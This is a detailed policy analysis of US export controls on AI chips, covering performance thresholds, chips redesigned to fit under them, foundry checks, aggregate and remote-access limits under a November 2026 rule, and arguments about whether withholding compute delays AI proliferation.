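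The limit clearly separates the two types, and it applies whether or not a product follows the industry standard for HBM, so a maker cannot avoid it by changing the name or format. Paragraph .c covers memory sold on its own, which a Chinese chip designer could attach to its own processor. It does not cover stacks already packaged with a processor, such as those in an H100, because BIS classifies the packaged product by its TPP and density.

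The H20 showed that the thresholds still left a gap. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just outside paragraph .b, but its memory delivered about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's. It was therefore slow for training but good at running models.

When the government required a license for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the company told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of them. The Financial Times reported that month that Intel had told its Chinese customers a chip needed a license if its memory bandwidth was at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, its input and output bandwidth was at least 1,100, or the two together came to at least 1,700. BIS did not put these figures into 3A090, so companies that had received no notice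 had to learn the limits from a supplier or the press.

### The limits of January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that combined a speed limit, a TPP of 21,000, with a memory limit, a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the main type of working memory in computers, and HBM is one form of it. The measure adds up the bandwidth between the chip and all its DRAM, inside or outside the package. If a chip reaches some memory through its links to other chips, the exporter can count that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must count it as one or the other.

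A chip must be below both limits to qualify for case-by-case review. The H200 is well below them, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at 20,918, and has bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of at least 36,000 and bandwidth of about 8,000. BIS named the H200 and MI325X as examples in the rule, and the limits appear to have been set to admit them and keep out the next generation. The H200 qualifies only because TPP excludes the gains from sparsity. Its advertised speed includes them and would give it a TPP of 31,664.

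These limits only affect how officials review an application. The H200 still needs a license because its TPP is more than three times the threshold for paragraph .a. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that BIS still presumes denial in most cases for .a chips bound for China. BIS also presumes denial for a chip below both limits if the application includes neither the required certification nor a commitment to provide it before export.

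The rule has no limit on interconnect bandwidth, which was central to the 2022 controls and part of the reported H20 criteria. Applicants must still disclose it, along with the amount of memory in the package and the chip's power consumption at full speed, and explain any change in the specifications since launch. The testing laboratory must then confirm that the processing performance, memory and interconnect bandwidth, and memory capacity are no higher than the applicant stated. BIS also limits the aggregate TPP of a product's shipments to China to half that of its shipments to US customers.

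Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The smaller gap applies only to buyers whose suppliers obtain a license, because the chip counted as uncontrolled still needs one.

Covington reports that the president imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips at the same time, in a proclamation of January 14, 2026. The proclamation identified the chips by similar but not identical performance figures. Chips made abroad would presumably incur the duty when they enter the United States for testing, according to Covington.

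### What a foundry can check

CSET notes that a chip's TPP can change between the foundry and the finished package. It rises when several dies are combined, and makers often lower it by disabling parts of a single die during testing and packaging. BIS's 2023 warning sign for foundries, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, was too narrow, and in January 2025 BIS said that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product, and contracts could stop the foundry from analyzing the customer's design.

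BIS therefore based a new test on two things that foundries can verify: the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. It presumes that a logic chip belongs in paragraph .a, and that its designer intends it for data centers, if the foundry made it with a process of 16/14 nanometers or below or with non-planar transistors. The presumption binds only foundries and the companies that package and test chips for others. They can overcome it in three ways:

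- An approved or authorized designer provides a data sheet or statement showing that the chip's TPP and density are below the limits. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and an agreement to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS. Under the 2025 text, a designer needs to have applied for approval to keep this status after April 13, 2026, and loses it 180 days after applying.
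- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same statement about the transistor count. The first list had 24 companies.

The count covers all the advanced logic dies in the package, so a customer cannot stay under the 30-billion limit by ordering two dies of 20 billion transistors each. To estimate the count, the foundry can multiply the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter. At 100 million per square millimeter, a die of 300 square millimeters reaches the limit. This method tends to overestimate, so a result below 30 billion is safe. In borderline cases, the foundry can use design software to get a more accurate count.

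For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports from 2029. The published rule does not give a higher figure for 2028. Under another paragraph, foundries must presume that chips below the limit are controlled, but BIS clearly meant "exceeding", the word it uses in its explanation.

The L4 has about 35.8 billion transistors and no HBM, so an unknown customer could have ordered a similar chip without triggering the 2023 warning sign, even though the chip would have been in paragraph .a. The 2025 presumption covers such a chip, but from 2029 its transistor count alone would be enough to overcome the presumption. Transistor count is also a poor indicator of what a chip is for. The presumption would treat Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors, as a data center AI chip if Apple were not an approved designer.

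## What thresholds miss: redesigned chips, ageing limits and total quantity

An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP and density exactly, but the limits can still fail to keep computing power from the companies BIS worries about. Chip makers redesign their products to fit the limits, ordinary chips get faster until the limits cover them, and buyers can buy more of the slower chips or rent fast ones abroad. BIS has tried to fix each weakness, usually after companies were already exploiting it.

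### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia was offering the A800 in China by November 2022, about a month after BIS announced its first limits. The A800 was a version of the A100 with the same 312 teraflops and TPP of 4,992, but its links to other Nvidia chips carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The slot that connects the chip to the rest of the computer added 64, and the total of 464 was below the transfer limit of 600.

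The H800 followed in 2023 with the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, which was more than three times the speed limit. Nvidia cut the chip's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and its newer slot added 128, for a total of 528. Nvidia also removed most of its 64-bit speed, which AI developers hardly need.

The slower links were a fairly small handicap for Chinese developers. They connect the chips inside one server, usually eight. Separate network cards carry data between servers, and Nvidia did not slow the chips' connection to those cards. If an H100 spent a fifth of a training run waiting for its links, that wait would last 2.25 times as long on an H800, and the whole run would take 25 percent longer. Programmers can reduce the delay by having the chip calculate while data is moving.

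BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the transfer limit, so paragraph .a covered both chips based on speed alone. The revision was due to take effect on November 17, 2023, but Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the new license requirement to its main data center chips from October 23.

Nvidia then designed a second set of chips for China. The best known is the H20, which uses the H100's silicon with most of the processing disabled. It does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Dividing by the die's area of 814 square millimeters gives a density of 2.9. A die of that size would have fallen under paragraph .b at a TPP of 2,400, which is 32 points above the H20's.

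Nvidia came almost as close to the limits with three other chips. The L20 uses the RTX 4090's die of 609 square millimeters. At that size, the density limit of 3.2 is the stricter one and allows a TPP of up to 1,949. The L2 uses the L4's smaller die, so its TPP has to stay below 1,600. The RTX 4090 D is a gaming card, so only the TPP limit of 4,800 applied to it.

| Chip | TPP at which BIS's 2023 limits would have covered it | Actual TPP |
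|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 2,368 |
| L20 | 1,949 | 1,912 |
| L2 | 1,600 | 1,544 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,800 | 4,707 |

All four have a TPP between 96 and 99 percent of the level at which the controls would have begun. Chip makers can reach almost any TPP they choose by disabling parts of a die.

BIS had expected some of this. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips below the main limit whose sale might still defeat the purpose of the rule. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping these chips, and BIS could restrict them later. But the H20, L20 and L2 fall below the gray zone's lower limit, so Nvidia could sell them in China without notifying BIS.

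The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's, because BIS no longer counted link speed. For a single user running a model that fills 70 gigabytes, the H20 was better than the H100, even though Nvidia could sell only the H20 freely. Its faster memory allows at most 57 tokens per second, against 48 on the H100.

The government responded with its April 2025 notice to Nvidia, and BIS did not change 3A090. The January 2026 memory limit does not affect chips like the H20, because it applies only to chips fast enough to fall under 3A090.

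### Whether redesign makes the controls futile

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that controls aimed at hardware are futile. They reported that Chinese companies, notably Tencent, were using restricted chips and also writing software that got more out of the weaker chips they could buy legally. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent language model that they said ran on H20s. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 52 billion of 389 billion. Such models need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic, which suits the H20.

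The argument is right about the H20 but too broad as a general claim. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's TPP, and better software does not remove that gap, since a developer with H100s can use the same software. The use of restricted chips is a separate failure, because it means that someone broke the rules or bought the chips before the rules applied, and no redefinition of an AI chip would have prevented that.

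Aarne and Petrie reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the 2023 revision, finding that buyers had turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. They were thinking of the most powerful chips, for which the revision did largely close the legal route. Between October 2023 and April 2025, no American company could freely sell China a data center chip with even a fifth of the H100's TPP. The legal route stayed open for chips suited to running models, because BIS had left memory bandwidth out of its thresholds.

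### Limits that go out of date

Even if no company designed its chips around a limit, the limit would gradually fall relative to the chips on the market. The limit of 4,800 that BIS chose in October 2022 was about 30 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, and is 13 percent of the TPP of the later B200. Chips for ordinary products benefit from the same manufacturing improvements, so they also get closer to the limit.

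CSET has cited server processors, the general-purpose chips that run websites and databases, as an ordinary product that the limits come to cover. Intel has added circuits for multiplying tables of numbers to its server processors so customers can run small AI models without separate chips. The Xeon 6980P, released in 2024, has 128 cores, each of which can do 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. At its basic speed of 2 billion cycles per second, it does about 524 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 4,200. At 2.3 billion cycles it would reach 4,800, and Intel advertises higher speeds for ordinary work. Outside estimates of its silicon area give a density of about 1.8 at the basic speed, which would already place it in paragraph .b. Nobody would choose this processor to train a leading model, but it gets no exemption, because Intel sells it for data centers.

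If BIS raises the limit to avoid covering ordinary products, it also admits chips that were recently among the best. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the government would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent share. Five weeks later BIS published limits that both chips meet, the MI325X by less than half a percent on TPP. Officials had picked the products before writing the number, so an exporter can infer little from it about how much computing power BIS considers dangerous.

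The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the government had restricted nine months earlier. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, and it was one of the fastest AI chips on sale for much of 2024.

### Fixed, scheduled and relative limits

A fixed limit, such as 4,800, is the easiest for companies to plan around. But officials have to revise it repeatedly, as they did in the 1990s when they kept raising the limits for supercomputers, and each revision invites lobbying. A fixed limit suits a government that wants to deny someone a particular ability, provided that ability requires chips above the limit.

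A scheduled limit rises on dates that officials announce in advance. BIS already uses one for the transistor counts that foundries check. If BIS had scheduled its speed limit to double every two years from October 2022, the limit would have reached 9,600 in October 2024 and 19,200 in October 2026. Companies would know when they could sell each product, and officials would not need to debate the limit every year. But the schedule depends on a forecast. Nvidia's data center chips doubled their 16-bit speed every 1.43 years in the data that Del Sozzo and colleagues examined, so a two-year schedule would fall steadily behind them. If chips improved more slowly than forecast, the limit would rise faster than it needed to.

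A relative limit is tied to a benchmark, such as the performance of the best American chip. A limit of 30 percent of Nvidia's best chip would have been about 4,750 when that chip was the H100 and 10,800 once it was the B200. Regulators would not need to forecast chip performance, but chip makers would gain a new way to influence the rules. The B200 is much faster than the H100 partly because Nvidia put two large dies in one package. Under a relative limit, that decision would have let every company sell faster chips to China.

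The choice between a fixed limit and one that moves with the technology depends on how large a lead the United States wants. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the country had previously used a "sliding scale" to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible." BIS introduced its first fixed limit three weeks later. The January 2026 policy is closer to the sliding scale, because it lets officials consider sales of chips one generation behind the B200.

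BIS nevertheless wrote the policy with a fixed TPP limit of 21,000. If chips kept improving at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chip three years after the B200 would have a TPP of about 154,000. The limit would be 14 percent of that, and Chinese buyers would probably have lost interest in chips below it.

### Many permitted chips

Even a perfect limit on each chip would not limit the number of chips. Matching the TPP of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,700 H20s. The H20s would use nearly four times as much electricity, since each draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, and programmers would have to divide the work among many more chips. These are serious drawbacks in training. For running models, the H20s would be better because they would have about eight times the memory bandwidth in total. A limit on each chip therefore makes a given amount of computing much more expensive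 for some work and hardly more expensive for other work, but it does not cap total computing power.

Officials can cap aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of every chip in a shipment, a country or a data center. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used such totals worldwide. It set no country limit for the 18 closest partners of the United States and a presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo. For the countries in between, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives an allocation of 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s, to cover 2025 to 2027. A country that gave the US government certain assurances could double its allocation.

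The rule had separate provisions for small buyers and large cloud companies. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), an exporter could send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Cloud companies from the United States and its close partners could apply for a single approval to build data centers in most of the world. Approved companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million chips could therefore put up to 70,000 in India, more than India's basic allocation.

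The exception for small buyers was the weak point. A White House fact sheet said their orders would not count against a country's allocation. Thirty recipients, each taking the maximum for one year, would together have received more than the country's three-year allocation. Legitimate buyers such as universities and hospitals might never come close to that total, but a smuggler with thirty shell companies could reach it.

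BIS never tested the system. Morrison Foerster writes that the agency gave up enforcing the rule amid protests from industry and US partners. The evidence on country limits therefore shows how companies and governments reacted to them, not how well they worked. The partners objected to how the rule ranked them as well as to the quantity limits, since it treated Poland and Switzerland less favorably than Germany and France.

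The January 2026 policy sets a different type of total, capping shipments to China and Macau at half of what US customers receive. If US customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, with an aggregate TPP of about 7.9 billion, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India. The cap keeps American buyers ahead in supplies of the same chip, as intended. It is a poor way to hold China's computing power to any particular level, because the permitted amount grows with American demand and each product has its own cap.

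### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

All of these totals count only shipped chips, but a company in Shenzhen can instead rent time on chips in Malaysia over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally. Many stayed in local data centers that Chinese companies paid to use, which appeared to be legal.

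BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, published in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026, is the first rule to set a numerical threshold for such renting. It calls the same chips as before "SI semiconductors" because an executive order now requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will give restricted companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can offer them up to 757 H100s without passing the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750. The limit is 333 chips for the B200 and 2,403 for the older A100.

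For training, 12 million TPP is a small amount. It equals 750,000 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, and real programs might achieve 40 percent of that peak. At that rate a customer would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level of training at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The same amount is much more useful for running models, since a few hundred H100s can serve many users. BIS says it wants to cover both uses. A low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large total from small amounts.

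BIS also tries to prevent that by counting "linked data centers" together. These are separate sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. An operator with 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia has about 6.3 million TPP at each site. If it links the sites and rents all the chips to a Chinese company, the total is about 12.7 million and the license requirement applies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) points out that digital links are enough, so ordinary cloud services spread over several sites can count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted companies from the rest.

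The linking test still leaves a gap because it adds up the chips supplied to a data center, not the chips a customer obtains. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,000, and each operator would be under the limit. The company could hardly train one large model across them, but it could run a copy of a finished model at each operator to answer users' questions.

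### Who counts as a restricted customer

Law firms describe the covered companies differently, and the differences affect customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies located in a D:5 country, or owned or controlled by people there. BIS's description of the license requirement mentions only a company's headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters. The broader wording probably comes from the checks that BIS expects. A supplier has to find out whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers, and Holland & Knight thinks this extends the definition of an ultimate parent to include control.

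The list of countries has changed too. Earlier in 2026, BIS amended its regulations to remove Cambodia from the D:5 group, following a State Department decision of November 2025. A Cambodian customer therefore appears to be outside the new control, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Cambodia as a D:5 country.

The same confusion arises over where exporters need a license to ship chips. BIS names five new countries, and Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates. Only the five are new, because the Emirates are in group D:4 and exporters already needed a license to ship there under the 2023 revision.

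It is also unclear whose use counts toward the 12 million. Katten and National Law Review (2026) refer to access for "a" company, while Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight refer to access for companies, in the plural. An operator that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms provides about 15.8 million TPP in all but 1.6 million to each. It would need a license only if the firms' use is added together.

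According to Holland & Knight, the requirement also extends to customers from outside the D:5 countries that train models for a D:5 company or provide models to one. A Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a bank in Beijing would be covered. The chip supplier must ask the data center how it checks its customers and keep the answers. If the data center can't or won't answer, Katten and Holland & Knight say BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Jones Day and National Law Review call this only a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

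BIS exempts computing power that a company uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which it considers less of a threat to national security. Holland & Knight quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Product suggestions in an online shop qualify, as does video ranking in a social media app. Operators must file a report to use the exemption.

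The exemption brings back the main problem with controlling uses, because an outsider would struggle to tell a cluster that ranks videos from one that trains a language model. Under the word "exclusively", a company that used the cluster for both would lose the exemption, but BIS depends on the operator to notice and report the mixed use.

### The 90 days and the first objections

Data centers that were already providing restricted companies with more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS decides on applications case by case and writes that data centers that continue to exceed the limit without a license will "face future export restrictions". *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the international law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

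An older provision complicates these operators' position. The 2023 revision required a license for chips going to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now says this phrase always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. A data center with 200 H100s has about 3.2 million TPP, far below the new limit, but if a Chinese firm rents 150 of them, BIS considers that the data center's chips needed a license all along. A larger operator that applies within the 90 days may be supplying evidence of its own past violations.

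*BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that this amounts to a retroactive ban. The 2023 text did not mention renting, and companies had built data centers on the understanding that it was legal. BIS's guidance from May 2025 supports the objection. According to Mondaq's summary, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That warning would have been strange if the rental already needed a license whenever a Chinese company was the main user. BIS can reply that it was describing a separate prohibition, and some of the rentals it warned about would have been too small to matter under the 2023 provision. Still, a company that read the guidance in 2025 had good reason to think ordinary commercial renting was allowed.

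The objection about legal authority applies to future rentals as well as past ones. BIS regulates exports, and WilmerHale notes that the new rule appears to extend to a service that companies outside the United States provide. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have expanded its powers over remote access, and WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", and the rule formally still requires licenses for chips, not for rentals.

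That defense works best for new shipments, because BIS has long been able to refuse an export because of how the buyer will use it. It is weaker for a Malaysian operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and takes on a Chinese customer in 2027. The chips stay where they are, so BIS has to treat taking on the new customer as a transfer of the chips within Malaysia.

Operators have practical complaints too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle a data center to learn who its customers' customers are, or protect it if it has to cut off service. A Malaysian operator could have a contract that requires it to serve a reseller that refuses to name its clients, while its American supplier refuses to ship more chips until the reseller names them.

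## The argument that fewer chips slow the spread of advanced AI

Export controls on AI chips serve their purpose only if withholding chips keeps advanced AI from somebody, or at least makes them wait for it. The case that it does is often called the non-proliferation argument, after the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It has four premises:

1. Developers need large amounts of compute to build advanced AI.
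2. Governments can keep chips away from particular buyers.
3. Those buyers cannot soon replace the chips.
4. The delay is worth having, either for military advantage or to give other people time to prepare.

All four are partly true. How true they need to be depends on whether a government wants to stop an actor from ever getting a capability, delay when the actor gets it, or limit how much the actor can use it. Supporters of chip controls often treat these three aims as one.

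### Stopping, delaying and limiting use

The most demanding aim is to stop advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty against building AI that is far more capable than people at every mental task. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without more chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, and they accept that better algorithms would soon make any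 fixed limit out of date. Both groups therefore think chip limits alone would not be enough.

US officials have more often aimed at delay. In his 2022 speech calling for the largest possible lead, Sullivan described computing as one of a few fields that multiply a country's strength in many others. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, thought the controls that followed went further. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), he saw them as an attempt to cripple large parts of China's technology industry, because together they blocked chips, design software, chipmaking machines and the components of those machines.

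Chip controls limit use when an actor has an advanced model but lacks the chips to run it widely. Anyone can download Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), it has 2.8 trillion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200s. The 757 H100s that a foreign data center can offer restricted companies without a license could hold at most 21 copies. Each copy can serve many users at once, but 21 would be too few to serve a country.

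In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to stop terrorists and rogue states from getting any advanced chips. They expect rival great powers, however, to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

### Compute and catching up

There is strong evidence that computation affects how capable AI models are. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. The correlation probably overstates the effect of chips alone, since the developers with the most chips also tend to have the most researchers and data.

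The premise that advanced AI requires many chips holds for large general-purpose models, but some dangerous models need very little compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers trained it with about 10^20 operations, which one H100 could do in about three days. Similar programs might help someone design a biological weapon, and controls on large quantities of chips do almost nothing about them.

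Even for those models, better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Pilz, Heim and Brown write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on compute. The function f_h depends on the price and speed of chips, and turns the money into a number of operations. The function f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms, and turns the operations into performance. Both improve over time. Training a program to recognize 93 percent of the images in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

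These improvements have two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described earlier for training data. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it gets cheaper. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which is why Aarne and Petrie expect developers with more chips to stay ahead.

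Suppose a model must reach a certain level of performance before it can find unknown flaws in software. The developer with the most compute trains such a model first. Later a medium-sized company can do so, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest developer has models with abilities the others can't match. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will usually appear first at the largest developers and then spread.

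Export controls mostly affect f_h. They reduce the number of operations a developer can buy, but the developer can still use any algorithm that becomes public.

### A tenfold disadvantage in months

How long a developer with less compute must wait to match a leader depends on how fast algorithms improve. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continued, a follower limited to 10 units of compute could match a model trained with 100 units after about 27 months.

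| Months after the leader's model | Compute needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 50 |
| 16 | 25 |
| 24 | 12.5 |
| 27 | About 10 |

The follower catches up with that model after about 27 months. The delay is the halving time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the compute disadvantage, here 8 × log2(10), or 26.6 months. A hundredfold disadvantage gives a delay of about 53 months. Each time the follower doubles its compute, the delay shortens by eight months.

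The estimate is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave a range of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which puts the delay between 17 and 47 months. They studied models from 2012 to 2023, and progress may have been faster since then. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate the delay would be 20 months.

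Controls can also prolong the delay by keeping the follower on old hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. A follower that could buy the newest chips would benefit from this as well as from better algorithms. If algorithms improved at the eight-month rate, it would close the tenfold gap in 20 months instead of 27.

A country with a tenth of another's total compute may face no delay in training advanced AI. If one country has a million chips divided equally among five developers, and each uses a quarter of its share for its largest training run, that run has 50,000 chips. A country with 100,000 chips can match it by putting half of them into a single run. It would then have only 50,000 chips left for experiments and for answering users, so the shortage would limit use long before it delayed training.

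The delay also disappears if the leader publishes its model's weights or someone steals them, because the follower then needs enough chips to run the model but not to train it. A follower can shorten the delay by training its own model on the leader's answers. Even if it has to train from scratch, a tenfold compute disadvantage lasts about 16 months if its compute doubles every year.

Secrecy makes followers wait longer. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. If the methods that reach a follower improve only half as fast as the leader's, the wait grows from 27 months to 53.

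A lead also loses its value when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute gains almost nothing on that task. A lead should stay valuable for longer on tasks with no obvious ceiling, such as military planning against an opponent who also has AI.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. At the eight-month rate, a six-month gap is equivalent to having only about 1.7 times less compute. If their estimate is right, either the compute used for the two countries' best models differs much less than their chip totals suggest, or Chinese companies catch up by means other than public improvements in algorithms.

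### Whether governments can keep chips from a buyer

The fullest case for controlling chips rather than other ingredients of AI comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identify four properties that make compute easier to govern:

- Detectability: outsiders can notice large AI data centers. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting the cooling.
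- Excludability: the owner of a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict RSA, a method of encryption.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure their speed, which is what lets BIS use thresholds.
- Supply chain concentration: a few companies control the essential steps. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia has over 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs.

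They rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

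These ratings are reasonable judgments, but they compare compute with other things governments might control, so compute can be the easiest ingredient to withhold and still be hard to withhold.

Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6.4 megawatts before cooling, roughly what a medium-sized factory uses. Scher and Thiergart point out that the chips do not look distinctive and that performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After three years at that rate, the same computing power would need only about 1.6 megawatts. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of looking for data centers.

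Chip controls assume that officials can verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect chips that pass through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The controls provide none of these abilities. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses renting, but relies largely on what suppliers and operators learn about their customers.

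Smugglers and front companies have evaded the chip controls. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites congressional testimony that Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million chiplets, small dies that form part of larger processors. It also describes a smuggling ring that reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips and sent them through Malaysia.

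*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws a discouraging parallel between chip controls and CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and its growing list of controlled goods weakened enforcement and gave members reasons to depart from the shared policy.

Martijn Rasser, a technology policy analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief, replies that no export control is leakproof and that the goal should be to make evasion costly, risky and small in scale. The arithmetic supports him if the aim is delay. If smuggling doubles a follower's compute from 10 percent of the leader's to 20 percent, the delay falls from about 27 months to 19, which is a serious loss but still leaves a long delay. His reply fails if the aim is to stop a small group from running a dangerous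 open-weight model, because the group may need only a few dozen chips.

### Chips and fissile material

Belfield calls the October 2022 controls the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, notes that they can be useful even though the two technologies differ. For example, a government could track chips the way it tracks nuclear materials.

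| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Large, specialized and expensive plants | Large, specialized and expensive plants |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each dual-use item that the main nuclear exporters control | One company for some essential steps |
| Detection at a border | Radiation gives it away | Nothing distinctive to detect |
| Useful life | Thousands of years | A few years for leading developers |
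| Copying the product | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone can copy a model's weights almost for free |
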